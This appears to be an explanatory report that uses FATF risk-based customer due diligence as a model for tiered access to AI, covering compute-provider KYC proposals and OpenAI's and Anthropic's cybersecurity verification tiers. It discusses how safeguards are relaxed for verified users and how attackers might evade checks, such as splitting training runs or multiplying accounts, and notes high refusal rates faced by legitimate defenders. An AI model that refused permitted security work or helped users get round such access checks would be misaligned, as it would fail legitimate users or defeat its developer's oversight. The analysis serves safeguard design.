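# Risk-Based Customer Due Diligence under FATF Standards as a Model for Graduated Access to AI

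## What is the risk-based approach, and why is it proposed for AI access?

The risk-based approach is a rule about how closely a firm should check its customers. A bank that follows it estimates how likely each customer is to use an account for crime and how much harm would result, then checks riskier customers more closely. These checks, called customer due diligence, consist of identifying the customer and its owners, learning what the account is for, and monitoring it afterwards. They can be simplified, standard or enhanced. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. Since about 2023, writers on AI policy have proposed applying the method to AI, and some of the companies that train the most capable models now decide who may use them in a way that looks similar.

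### Money laundering and FATF

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime so that the criminal can spend them as if they were legal income. Suppose a drug dealer has a million dollars in cash. He can mix it with the revenue of a restaurant he owns, send it to a company abroad to pay fake invoices, and have that company lend it back to him to buy a house. Almost every step passes through a bank or a similar firm, and no step looks criminal on its own. In terrorist financing, the money often comes from legal sources, and the crime is using it to fund terrorists. A bank can seldom detect either crime from the transaction alone, so the rules require it to learn about the customer.

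The G7 governments set up FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 to tackle drug money, and its remit later grew to cover terrorism and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The legal scholar Sara De Vido notes in *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (Oxford International Organizations, 2015) that FATF lacks a binding founding instrument and that its acts are only recommendations. The forty Recommendations, their interpretive notes and a glossary make up FATF's Standards (2012), which FATF last amended in June 2026.

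The Recommendations apply to banks through national law. Member governments commit to implementing them and to undergoing mutual evaluations, a form of peer review. Assessors examine whether the country has the required laws and powers (technical compliance) and whether its system achieves results (effectiveness). FATF publishes the report and uses follow-up reviews to track whether the country fixes the problems. Regional bodies modelled on FATF evaluate countries outside its membership, and a country with serious gaps can end up on a public list. A bank therefore answers to a national supervisor under a statute that its government drafted knowing it would be evaluated. De Vido judges that this process has a concrete effect on members' legislation, even though the Recommendations are soft law.

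According to FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Guidance* (2025), compliance with Recommendation 1, which contains the risk-based approach, rose by 24% through the follow-up process of FATF's fourth round of evaluations. This is FATF's own figure, and it measures how well countries meet the standard, not how much money laundering they prevent.

### What FATF means by risk

FATF's *Draft Revised Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach for the Banking Sector* treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A threat is a person, object or activity that could cause harm, such as the drug dealer above. A vulnerability is anything the threat can exploit or that helps it, such as an account that accepts large cash deposits and sends them abroad the same day. Consequence is the harm that results. That account carries little risk in a town with no criminals to use it,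 and criminals can do little with an account that only receives a state pension.

FATF gives no formula for combining the three. A footnote in the draft exempts banks from calculating probabilities because the volume of illicit transactions is unknown. The assessment usually produces a risk class (low, medium or high), which determines the level of checks.

Suppose a bank takes on 1,000 new customers and has 1,000 staff hours to check them. Under a uniform rule, each customer gets one hour. Under a risk-based rule, the bank first sorts them by risk, and might find 900 people who want an ordinary account for a local salary and 100 companies with foreign owners and large cash turnover. If it spends twenty minutes on each of the 900, it uses 300 hours and has seven hours left for each of the 100. The risky customers get seven times as much scrutiny as under the uniform rule, and the ordinary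 ones get their accounts sooner, with no increase in total staff hours. This gain depends entirely on accurate sorting, because a launderer who passes for a salaried employee gets only twenty minutes of checking instead of an hour.

FATF's draft guidance acknowledges that the risk-based approach is not a "no failures" approach, because a bank may take every reasonable measure and still be used by a criminal. Supervisors should therefore not conclude from a single isolated incident that a bank's controls are unsound. But low risk does not excuse a bank from assessing risk.

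### From option to obligation

In the 2003 version of the Recommendations, the risk-based approach applied only in some areas. Between 2007 and 2009, FATF published guidance papers on how particular trades might use it, from banks and casinos to estate agents and dealers in precious stones. The February 2012 revision moved the approach to Recommendation 1, which directs countries to identify, assess and understand their risks and calls the approach an "essential foundation" of the whole system. The draft banking guidance states that applying it is "not optional". *What are the international standards for AML/CFT?*, from the Asia/Pacific regional body APG, lists the duty to carry out a national risk assessment first among the key changes of 2012.

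Under the earlier text, firms had to do more where risks were higher, but governments did not have to let them do less where risks were lower. CFATF's *Recommendation 1*, the Caribbean regional body's copy of that text, says only that countries "may decide to allow simplified measures" in lower-risk cases. FATF changed this in February 2025. The table compares the earlier text with the changes FATF announced in its notice of 25 February.

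| Subject | Before February 2025 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit between measures and risk | Measures must be "commensurate" with the risk | Measures must be "proportionate" to it |
| Simplified measures where risk is lower | Countries may allow them | Countries must allow and encourage them |
| Firms' own grading of checks | Firms may vary their measures by type and level of risk | Firms must consider doing so |
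| Supervisors | Review a firm's risk profile and risk assessment | Also review how the firm mitigates its risks, so as to avoid overcompliance |
| Customers the firm never meets in person | An example of potentially higher risk | An example of it only where the firm has not taken suitable precautions |

In ordinary English "commensurate" and "proportionate" hardly differ, but FATF wanted a term that people working on access to banking already used. It defined a proportionate measure as one that appropriately corresponds to the identified level of risk and effectively mitigates it. The more significant change, in the second row, is from permission to duty, which addresses a problem of incentives. A bank that checks too little may be fined, whereas a bank that turns away a poor customer with few documents loses very little, so without pressure to relax checks, a cautious compliance officer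 will tend to check everyone strictly.

FATF's stated reason for the risk-based approach is the roughly 1.4 billion people without a bank account, though its notice includes no estimate of how many of them due diligence has kept out. FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, gave a second reason when FATF launched a toolkit for national risk assessments. With a proportionate response, she said, "activity isn't driven into the dark where we cannot see it". People whom banks refuse still move money, but through channels that banks don't monitor.

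New guidance on financial inclusion followed in June 2025, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025) describes it as a collection of country experiences with no single model to copy. Exclusion is not a sign of innocence, and the earlier draft guidance for banks warned that some people lack accounts because of a record of dishonesty and may need enhanced checks.

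Discretion has depended on experience throughout. The older interpretive note says that discretion suits sectors with more capacity and experience in this work, and the draft guidance advises countries with inexperienced banks to prescribe the measures in detail until the banks have learned. An industry new to the approach would therefore start with detailed rules.

### One model, two kinds of user

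Business customers commonly use an AI model through an application programming interface (API). Their software sends requests over the internet to the model, which runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. Because the customer never holds a copy of the model, the developer can record requests, refuse some of them and close the account. The developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded a model to their own machine.

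Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and use classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers) to block what the models fail to refuse. These safeguards mainly assess text, which often does not reveal who is asking or why. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a security firm that uses AI to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so they can be repaired, and an unknown entity in North Korea that wants the same capability. Both could send identical requests. A developer that treats all users the same must either refuse the security firm or serve the attacker.

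FATF's three factors fit this case fairly well. The model's capability counts as a vulnerability because an attacker would exploit it, and it is the same for every customer. The threat is the user. If the developer can tell users apart, it can relax the safeguards for some and keep them for the rest, creating access tiers with different conditions of entry. BlueDot's explainer lists ways to do this, nearly all from banking: proof of identity, questions about intended use, a risk profile for each customer, monitoring of inputs and outputs, and a report to the police when something looks wrong. It also suggests that the checks need not be permanent, since a capability may stop being dangerous once society has adapted to it. The drawbacks it lists are the cost, which could shut out some people and businesses, and the loss of privacy when a verified name is attached to everything a person has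 typed.

### The proposal for compute providers

The fullest early version of the idea concerned computing power. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers had no duty to find out who was renting. To close this gap, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require providers to run know-your-customer checks (KYC, the banking term for the identity side of due diligence) on anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. They argued against a blanket ban because a provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, whereas exported chips can't be recalled.

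Egan and Heim set the threshold in total arithmetic operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. For example, a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second does $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ in an hour, so a thousand of them running at full speed for thirty days perform about $2.6 \times 10^{24}$. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached. The provider would get a warning when a customer passed, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without having been checked.

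Above the threshold the provider would collect much of what a bank collects about a company:

- its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and board members;
- the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control or holds at least 25% of the ownership;
- a general account of what the computing power is for.

It would check these against government registries and then watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would report customers who fitted a government-defined "high-risk" profile to a new unit in the Department of Commerce. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs included sanctions listings, strong ties to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, requests for far more computing power than leading models need, and residence in a country on FATF's high-risk list. FATF's judgement of a country's banking rules would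 therefore have counted towards a decision about AI.

The financial rules also had weaknesses that could recur in AI. American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their deposits to avoid being reported, which is known as structuring. A developer could similarly split a training run across several providers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information to catch this, but acknowledged that antitrust law might prevent it. They also noted that reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering statute, stayed low from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise.

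These arguments all relied on analogy and had not been tested in a trial, and some depended on conditions at the time. Egan and Heim expected a light burden because the threshold would catch so few customers, but they also reported that training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest runs would grow by a factor of between eight and 64 in three years, and an unrevised threshold would catch many more customers. They did call for regular revision. They also conceded a harder problem, which is that a provider would find it very hard to verify what a customer says it is doing. A cloud provider sees chip-hours and the layout of the cluster, and some providers sell services designed so that they cannot look at the customer's data at all.

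### From computing power to the models themselves

Egan and Heim wrote about the development of AI systems, not their use. They noted that some models that already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons needed little computing power to train and would fall below any workable threshold. Their scheme would also miss someone who wants a finished model's help in breaking into a hospital network, because that person doesn't need to rent a computing cluster. As models became more useful to such people, attention moved to access to the models themselves. BlueDot's undated explainer describes both kinds of checks, by cloud providers on developers and by developers on users, and says that neither exists. It is out of date on the second, since developers now verify organizations, review intended uses, and bar some countries and owners. Feldman and colleagues have made a related proposal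 for biosecurity.

The move from cloud providers to model developers changes the problem in two ways. A developer that serves a model through an API receives the text of each request, so it knows much more than a cloud provider about what the customer is doing and intrudes more on the customer's privacy. It also has vastly more customers. Egan and Heim could ask for a full investigation of everyone above their threshold because they expected so few. They also outlined a basic identity check for all cloud customers, with full due diligence only for the largest, but the basic check was not essential to their scheme. A developer cannot investigate each of its API customers in depth, so if it wants to know its customers at all, it has to decide which ones warrant the full seven-hour investigation.

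## What decides how closely a customer is checked?

Under FATF standards, a customer's risk affects how thoroughly a bank must check him, but not whether it must check him at all. Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence, contains a fixed list of events after which a bank must check a customer. FATF specifies in a footnote to the interpretive note that the risk-based approach applies only to the extent of these checks, not to the list itself. When one of these events occurs, a bank may therefore check a low-risk customer lightly, but it may not skip the check.

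### What triggers a check

A bank must carry out due diligence when it:

- enters a business relationship, for instance by opening an account;
- carries out a one-off transaction above 15,000 dollars or euros, or certain wire transfers, for someone without an account;
- suspects money laundering or terrorist financing;
- doubts whether the identity information it already holds is true or adequate.

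The first event applies to anyone who opens an account, and the second to one-off customers, such as a tourist changing cash. FATF does not require a bank to identify a tourist who changes $10,000 once. But if he changes $6,000 on each of three days and the exchanges appear linked, the bank must treat them as a single exchange of $18,000 and identify him. The threshold is much lower for casinos ($3,000) and for companies that deal in virtual assets such as bitcoin ($1,000).

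Recommendation 16 sets the conditions for wire transfers. FATF (2025) revised it so that payment messages show more clearly who is sending and receiving the money. Countries have until the end of 2030 to prepare, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

Suspicion overrides every threshold and exemption. If a cashier suspects that a $200 exchange is part of a laundering scheme, the bank should normally identify the customer and report him to the state's financial intelligence unit.

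The fourth event requires the bank to recheck customers it has already accepted. A bank ordinarily need not identify the same person again at each transaction, and can rely on its earlier checks until it has a reason to doubt them. FATF's two examples of such a reason are a suspicion of money laundering and a material change in how the customer uses the account that does not fit the customer's business, as when a village bakery starts to receive large payments from abroad. The rules also apply to customers who joined before the country adopted them, though the bank may begin with the riskiest and most significant of these.

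### The four duties

Once one of these events has occurred, the bank has four duties.

The bank must first identify the customer, which means finding out who the customer claims to be, and then verify that claim using a reliable source the customer does not control. For a person, a passport usually serves both purposes. For a company, the bank collects its name, legal form, address, governing documents and the names of its senior managers, along with proof that the company exists, such as a certificate of incorporation. The bank must also identify the person opening the account and confirm that the company has authorized that person to act for it.

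The bank's second duty is to find the beneficial owner, which can mean following a chain of companies to a human being. FATF asks the bank to take "reasonable measures" to verify the owner's identity, and what is reasonable depends on the risk. FATF does not require this search when the customer is a company listed on a stock exchange that already makes companies disclose their owners publicly.

The bank must then understand what the customer wants the account for, and keep checking that the transactions fit that purpose. It needs to know the purpose to judge whether a payment is unusual. An $80,000 payment from Dubai is routine for a company that told the bank it exports machinery, but odd for one that said it runs a hairdresser's.

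All four duties apply to every customer, and the bank varies only how far it takes each one. Only the country can grant outright exemptions, and only in narrow cases. It may exempt a particular type of institution or activity if it has assessed the risk as low. It may also exempt a person who does financial business only occasionally, unless that business is transferring money. The bank must keep all the information it gathers until at least five years after the relationship ends.

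### Simplified, standard and enhanced checks

The standard level requires all four duties in full. For the other two levels, FATF gives examples, as guidance, of what a bank might drop or add. A bank may choose other measures that suit the risk.

| | Simplified | Standard | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the customer and its owners | Verify later, for example once transactions pass a set amount; update the data less often | Verify from reliable, independent sources before or while the relationship begins | Also gather information on occupation, assets and public records; update the data more often |
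| Purpose of the account | Infer it from the type of account or transaction | Understand it, and ask for information where appropriate | Ask for more detail, for the source of the money and for the reasons behind transactions |
| Monitoring | Look less closely, using a reasonable monetary threshold | Compare transactions with what the bank knows about the customer | Check more often and select patterns for further examination |
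| Decision to accept | No special rule | No special rule | Senior management approves |
| First payment | No special rule | No special rule | Comes from an account in the customer's name at a bank with similar standards |

If a new company imports furniture, a bank applying standard checks would obtain its certificate of incorporation, verify who owns it, note that it buys furniture abroad and sells it at home, and watch for payments that do not fit. At the enhanced level, the bank might also ask where the founders got their starting capital, request the contract behind the first large transfer, and have a senior manager approve the account. The added questions are mostly about money and motive. A launderer can pass an identity check by telling the truth, but to explain where the money came from he must invent a story that the bank can test.

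A bank looks at the customer, the country, and the product or channel to decide which level applies. FATF groups its examples of risk factors the same way.

| | Potentially lower risk | Potentially higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Financial firms that apply FATF's rules under effective supervision; listed companies with disclosure duties; public administrations and enterprises | Non-residents; companies that exist to hold personal assets; companies with nominee shareholders or bearer shares; cash-intensive businesses; ownership too complex for the business; unexplained distance between customer and bank |
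| Country | Effective system against money laundering; little corruption or other crime | Inadequate system; sanctions or embargoes; significant corruption or crime; funding or support for terrorism |
| Product or channel | Life insurance with a premium below $1,000 a year or $2,500 in one payment; pension policies that the holder cannot surrender early or use as collateral; limited accounts designed for financial inclusion | Private banking; anonymous transactions, possibly in cash; payments from unknown third parties; remote business without suitable precautions |

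(A nominee shareholder holds shares on someone else's behalf, and a bearer share belongs to whoever has the paper in hand. Both make it easy to hide an owner.)

The factors in the table describe situations in which a criminal would find it easier or harder to operate, and a bank can observe most of them on the first day. None of them is evidence of a crime. Most non-residents and most restaurants that take cash are honest, and a listed company can launder money. The risk also rises or falls with what the account is for, how much money will pass through it, and how regular or long-standing the relationship is.

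FATF requires a bank to consider all the relevant factors before it sets a customer's risk level, but assigns them no weights. A state-owned company from a country with serious corruption has one factor that lowers its risk and one that raises it, so two careful banks might well grade it differently.

The level of checking can also differ among the four duties. FATF suggests that a bank could apply normal checks when it accepts a customer and simplified or enhanced ones when it later monitors the customer, or the reverse. It warns that a low risk on identity does not imply a low risk on transactions. For example, a bank can establish in minutes that a public enterprise such as a national railway exists and who owns it, but still not know whether a manager there is paying his cousin for false invoices.

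The older wording, still found in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, gave the example of simplified measures that related "only" to accepting customers or to aspects of monitoring. Since February 2025, FATF's example has expressly included both at once. A bank that wants to apply simplified measures to a low-risk customer at both stages can now cite the text.

### Where the bank has no choice

A bank may not use simplified checks when it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing, however low it has rated the customer's risk, or when specific higher-risk scenarios apply. For example, a pensioner with a small savings account no longer qualifies for simplified checks once the bank suspects that her grandson is passing stolen money through it.

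A bank must apply enhanced measures wherever it identifies a higher risk. FATF also names cases in which particular measures are compulsory regardless of the bank's own risk assessment. The bank must then apply every measure FATF lists for that case, but it may vary the extent of each one.

The best-known case is the politically exposed person, someone who holds or has held a prominent public function, such as a minister. Such people can take bribes or divert public money, and they may have enough influence at home to discourage an investigation. Recommendation 12 requires a bank to have a system for recognizing foreign politically exposed persons among its customers and their beneficial owners. When it finds one, it must obtain senior management's approval for the relationship, monitor it more closely, and take reasonable measures to establish the source of wealth and the source of funds.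 Source of wealth means how the person acquired their whole fortune, and source of funds means where the money in this account came from. For example, a minister may have a genuine contract showing that the money came from the sale of his flat, but still be unable to explain how he could afford the flat on his salary.

A bank must take reasonable steps to identify customers who are domestic politicians or senior officials of international organizations, but it must apply the additional measures only if the relationship is higher risk. A French minister who opens a salary account in Paris may therefore get standard checks, while in Geneva, where she is a foreign politician, she gets the full set automatically. The requirements also cover family members and close associates, because a corrupt official may put money in their names. In life insurance, if a policy's beneficiary is a politically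 exposed person and the risk is higher, the bank must inform senior management before it pays out and scrutinize the whole relationship with the policyholder.

A foreign minister faces enhanced checks because of her rank alone, before anyone has examined her conduct. Many honest people face these checks as a result, which FATF accepts in exchange for a rule that banks cannot argue their way out of.

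A bank must also apply enhanced measures to customers from any country for which FATF has called for them. Before it provides accounts to a foreign bank, it must learn about that bank's business and reputation, assess its controls and get senior approval. A bank may not deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence in the country that licensed them and belong to no supervised group.

Banks often have to use judgement to decide how strictly to treat a customer with some link to a risky country, and they have found it hard to do this consistently on their own. The Dutch Association of Banks published a common baseline for the European Union's list of high-risk countries. It describes low-, neutral- and high-risk scenarios and specifies how a bank should approach each. FATF cites the baseline as good practice in its 2025 guidance on financial inclusion.

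Sanctions apply regardless of a customer's risk. When the UN Security Council designates a person under its terrorism or proliferation sanctions, banks must freeze that person's assets, and FATF states that the duties on proliferation are "not risk-based". A bank may use risk to decide how hard to look for attempts to evade the freeze, but not whether to apply it. In June, FATF (2026) amended Recommendation 6, on terrorist sanctions, so that these sanctions do not block the money and goods necessary for humanitarian assistance and basic human needs.

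### When the bank cannot finish its checks

If a bank cannot carry out the checks, it must not open the account or perform the transaction. If the customer already has an account, the bank must end the relationship. In either case, it must also consider reporting the customer. Failing to produce a document does not by itself prove wrongdoing, and FATF lets the bank decide whether to report.

This duty makes the other four hard to evade, because a customer who doesn't say who owns his company loses the account. Without it, the bank would note that the file was incomplete and continue to serve him.

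The duty can also shut out honest people without papers, but FATF softens it by requiring a bank to complete only the checks that suit the risk. The standard calls for reliable, independent "documents, data or information", which need not include a passport. In Sweden, the bankers' association and the migration agency designed a process, included as an example in FATF's 2025 guidance, in which the agency confirms an asylum seeker's identity to the bank online. The bank still verifies the customer from an independent source, without requiring a document he doesn't have.

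A bank may stop checking a customer and file a report instead if it reasonably believes that further checks would alert the customer. FATF forbids banks to reveal that they are reporting a customer, and a sudden series of questions about a transfer can give this away. Stopping the checks helps keep the customer from learning that investigators are looking.

### Limits on use in place of checks

When a bank knows little about a customer, it can often restrict what the customer can do instead of finding out more. Several of the rules above allow this, though FATF never states it as a general principle.

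Under the $15,000 threshold for one-off transactions, the bank does not need the tourist's name because the transaction is small. Similarly, the bank has less need to investigate the holder of a low-risk insurance policy, such as a pension policy that nobody can cash in early or pledge for a loan, because the policy is nearly useless to a launderer. FATF also allows a bank to open an account first and verify the customer soon afterwards, if waiting would disrupt normal business and the bank manages the risk. In the meantime, the bank should take measures such as limiting the number, type or amount of the customer's transactions.

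One of FATF's examples of a simplified measure is verifying a customer's identity only when transactions exceed a set amount. Repeating this check at several amounts creates a tiered account, in which the cap rises as the customer supplies more evidence. The invented scheme below has three tiers, and its last column gives the number of accounts a launderer would need to deposit a million dollars within a year.

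| Tier | Evidence the customer provides | Monthly deposit cap | Accounts needed for $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name, date of birth and phone number, without documents | $400 | 209 |
| 2 | An identity document, which the bank verifies | $4,000 | 21 |
| 3 | Also proof of address, occupation and source of income | None | 1 |

A street vendor without papers can start on tier 1 immediately and show a document when her business outgrows $400 a month. A launderer who wants to avoid showing any document needs 209 accounts, and coordinating that many takes a lot of work and leaves traces.

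A little arithmetic shows what the cap does. Let $p$ be the proportion of customers on a tier who are criminals, and $L$ the monthly cap. If every criminal deposits as much as he can, the average account takes in criminal money of

$$E = p \times L$$

each month. Suppose that one customer in 100 on tier 1 is a criminal, and that the document check on tier 2 brings this down to one in 1,000. Then $E$ is $0.01 \times 400 = 4$ dollars on tier 1 and $0.001 \times 4{,}000 = 4$ dollars on tier 2. The check made customers ten times safer, and the bank spent the whole gain on a cap ten times higher. Read in the other direction, a cap one-tenth the size did the same work as the document check.

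In practice nobody knows $p$, so regulators and banks set caps by judgement. The sum also rests on two assumptions that can fail.

One condition is that the bank can tell when a single person holds many accounts. FATF's rule on linked transactions addresses this for one-off payments, but a bank that has verified no names will struggle to apply it, and a customer can go to several banks. The lowest tier needs evidence that is easy for an honest person to give once and hard for anyone to produce 209 times. A phone number works only where numbers are hard to get in bulk.

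The other assumption is that harm grows with the amount of money. This is roughly true of laundering drug money but not of financing terrorism, since someone who needs $300 to prepare an attack can stay under the lowest cap. The difference matters especially for an AI developer that wants to copy the tiered account, because a cap on the number of requests from unverified users would do little if an attacker needed only one answer. Restricting the kind of help these users can get, with safeguards left on in the most dangerous subjects, would be closer to the pension policy, which is of little use to launderers.

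Limits of this second sort also let banks serve people they have good reason to distrust. In Singapore, the central bank works with retail banks to offer limited-purpose accounts to people at higher risk, such as those with convictions for serious financial crimes. According to FATF, the accounts meet basic banking needs and the banks monitor them more closely than usual. A bank that rejects an applicant or closes an account must have a clear process for reviewing the decision. Unlike the vendor on tier 1, whose account is capped because the bank knows too little about her, these customers face limits because of what the bank already knows about them, so providing more documents would not by itself raise their limits.

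Mexico grades bank accounts by level, and its central bank has added a level called Nivel 3 Bis for about four million small businesses that had struggled with low deposit limits. Value The Markets' *Banxico's Digital Payment Strategies for Small Businesses in Mexico* gives the cap on cash deposits as 3,000 UDIS (units of account that rise with inflation) and mentions proposals to cap electronic transfers at 12,000 to 15,000. These figures come from a financial news site, not the central bank's rules. If they are right, the account would accept four or five times as much by transfer as in cash. That would make sense under FATF's reasoning, because another bank has already checked the holder of the account a transfer comes from, and cash has no such history.

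The Mexican merchants also illustrate the main objection to caps, which is that a limit low enough to deter a launderer may make the account useless to an honest shopkeeper. A shop that reaches its deposit limit mid-month has to keep the rest of that month's takings in cash. In *Revised FATF guidance on inclusion finalized*, CGAP, a financial inclusion group, reads the 2025 guidance as a call for policymakers to consider how far people can use an account as well as whether they can get one. It concludes that tiered checks that widen access but restrict use may need to be reconsidered.

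## How do AI developers grade access today?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade access to their strongest models much as Mexican banks grade accounts. Almost anyone can use the general version with its safeguards on. Customers who want the safeguards relaxed have to show who they are and what work they do, and they need more evidence for more dangerous kinds of help.

Developers sometimes release a single model in both a general and a restricted version. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to customers in Anthropic's trusted access programs. Mythos's safeguards are designed to let those customers work on cybersecurity and the life sciences.

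The most detailed programs concern cybersecurity. A tester often has to write an exploit, code that uses a flaw to break in, to find out whether a flaw in a hospital's software matters. A model that refuses to write exploits for attackers also refuses the tester. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentions that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models.

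### Verifying the organization

OpenAI announced a status called Verified Organization in April 2025. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that organizations would need a government-issued ID to access certain future models through the API, and that each ID could verify one organization every 90 days. OpenAI said it introduced the requirement because a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies.

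By 10 August 2026, the check described in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* had two parts, and OpenAI could require either or both, depending on the product. For the business part, the organization gives its legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address, and accurate information about its activities or intended use. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the person applying may act for the organization. It may compare this information with business registers or tax records, and it may run "compliance or risk screening", which it does not define. For the identity part, a person presents an original physical document such as a passport and, if OpenAI asks, takes a selfie.

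A person may now verify only one account or organization, and may lose access for trying to verify more. Under the earlier 90-day rule, one willing passport holder could verify at least four organizations a year. An attacker who wants twenty verified accounts now needs twenty people with their own documents. The lowest tier of a capped bank account needs the same one-per-person limit.

Applicants have few ways to contest the result of OpenAI's identity check. Nobody can override it manually, OpenAI gives no further details about individual decisions, and applicants can retry or appeal only where OpenAI offers this. A refused organization keeps the access it already had. OpenAI accepts residence permits but not digital identity cards or scans, so some honest applicants will fail.

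Anthropic asks for almost the same things. As of 30 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an organization had to supply its legal name, address and business registration number. Its representative had to show a physical identity document and might also have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. Anthropic is more forgiving about failure, since it allows several attempts and lets an applicant who has used them up ask it to review the case.

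These checks cover the first of a bank's four duties. They establish that a company with that name exists and that a real person claims to represent it. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a further program, for cybersecurity, to learn what the company will do with the model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

In August 2026 OpenAI divided Daybreak, its cybersecurity program, into two tiers. In *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, OpenAI recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security work, which can help find new flaws and prove that an attacker could exploit them.

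The table shows what users in each tier could access on 30 November 2026, according to OpenAI. "Reduced refusals" means the model declines fewer security requests, but some safeguards remain.

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
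| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Blue approval gives customers fewer privileges on the newer models. Axios reported that at the launch in August, Blue customers got GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. By the end of November, customers with Blue approval alone got the same standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol as unapproved customers. OpenAI kept the relaxed versions of its stronger products for customers who had passed the stricter review, as a bank might offer capped accounts widely and private banking only to people it knows well. The change does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's opinion of Blue customers had changed.

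Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Red is for organizations, though OpenAI may make exceptions for some individuals. Applicants may have to describe their organization, security skills, planned defensive work and the workspace they will use. OpenAI then considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

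Red approval covers GPT-5.6 Cyber but not the newer GPT-6 Cyber, which requires a further approval. Before granting it, OpenAI must verify the organization's security setup. OpenAI's description of the tiers does not list the documents that would satisfy either review, so an outsider can't tell how much stricter the higher one is.

Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns Daybreak on for chosen staff or projects, and Daybreak must also be on for the request itself. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that know-your-customer checks on model use have to cope with huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software. OpenAI's practical answer is to investigate once and attach the result to an account, so that it does not have to ask who is behind each request.

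### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic publishes much more about the evidence it wants. Its program had one level of access until 6 October 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with three levels. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of 2 December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
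| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Evidence beyond verified identity | A description of the security work | Proof of a professional testing team | Authorization to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late | None |

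Organizations must also attest to security controls that get stricter from tier to tier. From Red Team Access upwards these include background checks.

What counts as proof of a professional team depends on who is applying. A penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to break into their systems and report how, needs only one item in its own name. A recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws, will do, and so will an accreditation from a body such as CREST. A smaller firm with nothing of this kind must meet four conditions:

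- its business registration is at least a year old;
- information about its testing services is public;
- at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security;
- it can show a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

A company's own red team, the staff who simulate attacks on their employer, must prove that the company runs a serious security program, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show certificates, published work or a redacted report. Government red teams face similar requirements but don't have to prove that they have a security program.

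This evidence serves the same purpose as a bank's question about where a customer's money came from. A fraudster posing as a small testing firm has to produce a year of history, two certified colleagues and a client. Anthropic asks for sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own website, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

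Much of the evidence shows skill rather than honesty. A hacking certificate shows that the holder can break into computers, but criminals can take the exam too. A client reference or an accreditation is better evidence of honesty, because it shows that other people have trusted the firm and that the firm has business to lose.

The limits on users do some of the work that a deposit cap does at a bank. Suppose that one approved user in 1,000 would misuse the access or let someone steal it. If users behave independently, the chance of at least one such case in an organization with $n$ users is

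$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

This gives about 7% for 75 users and 2.5% for 25. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, but the ratio between the two results is about the same for any small probability. Allowing a third as many people lets Anthropic cut the risk from each organization by about two-thirds without learning anything more about the users.

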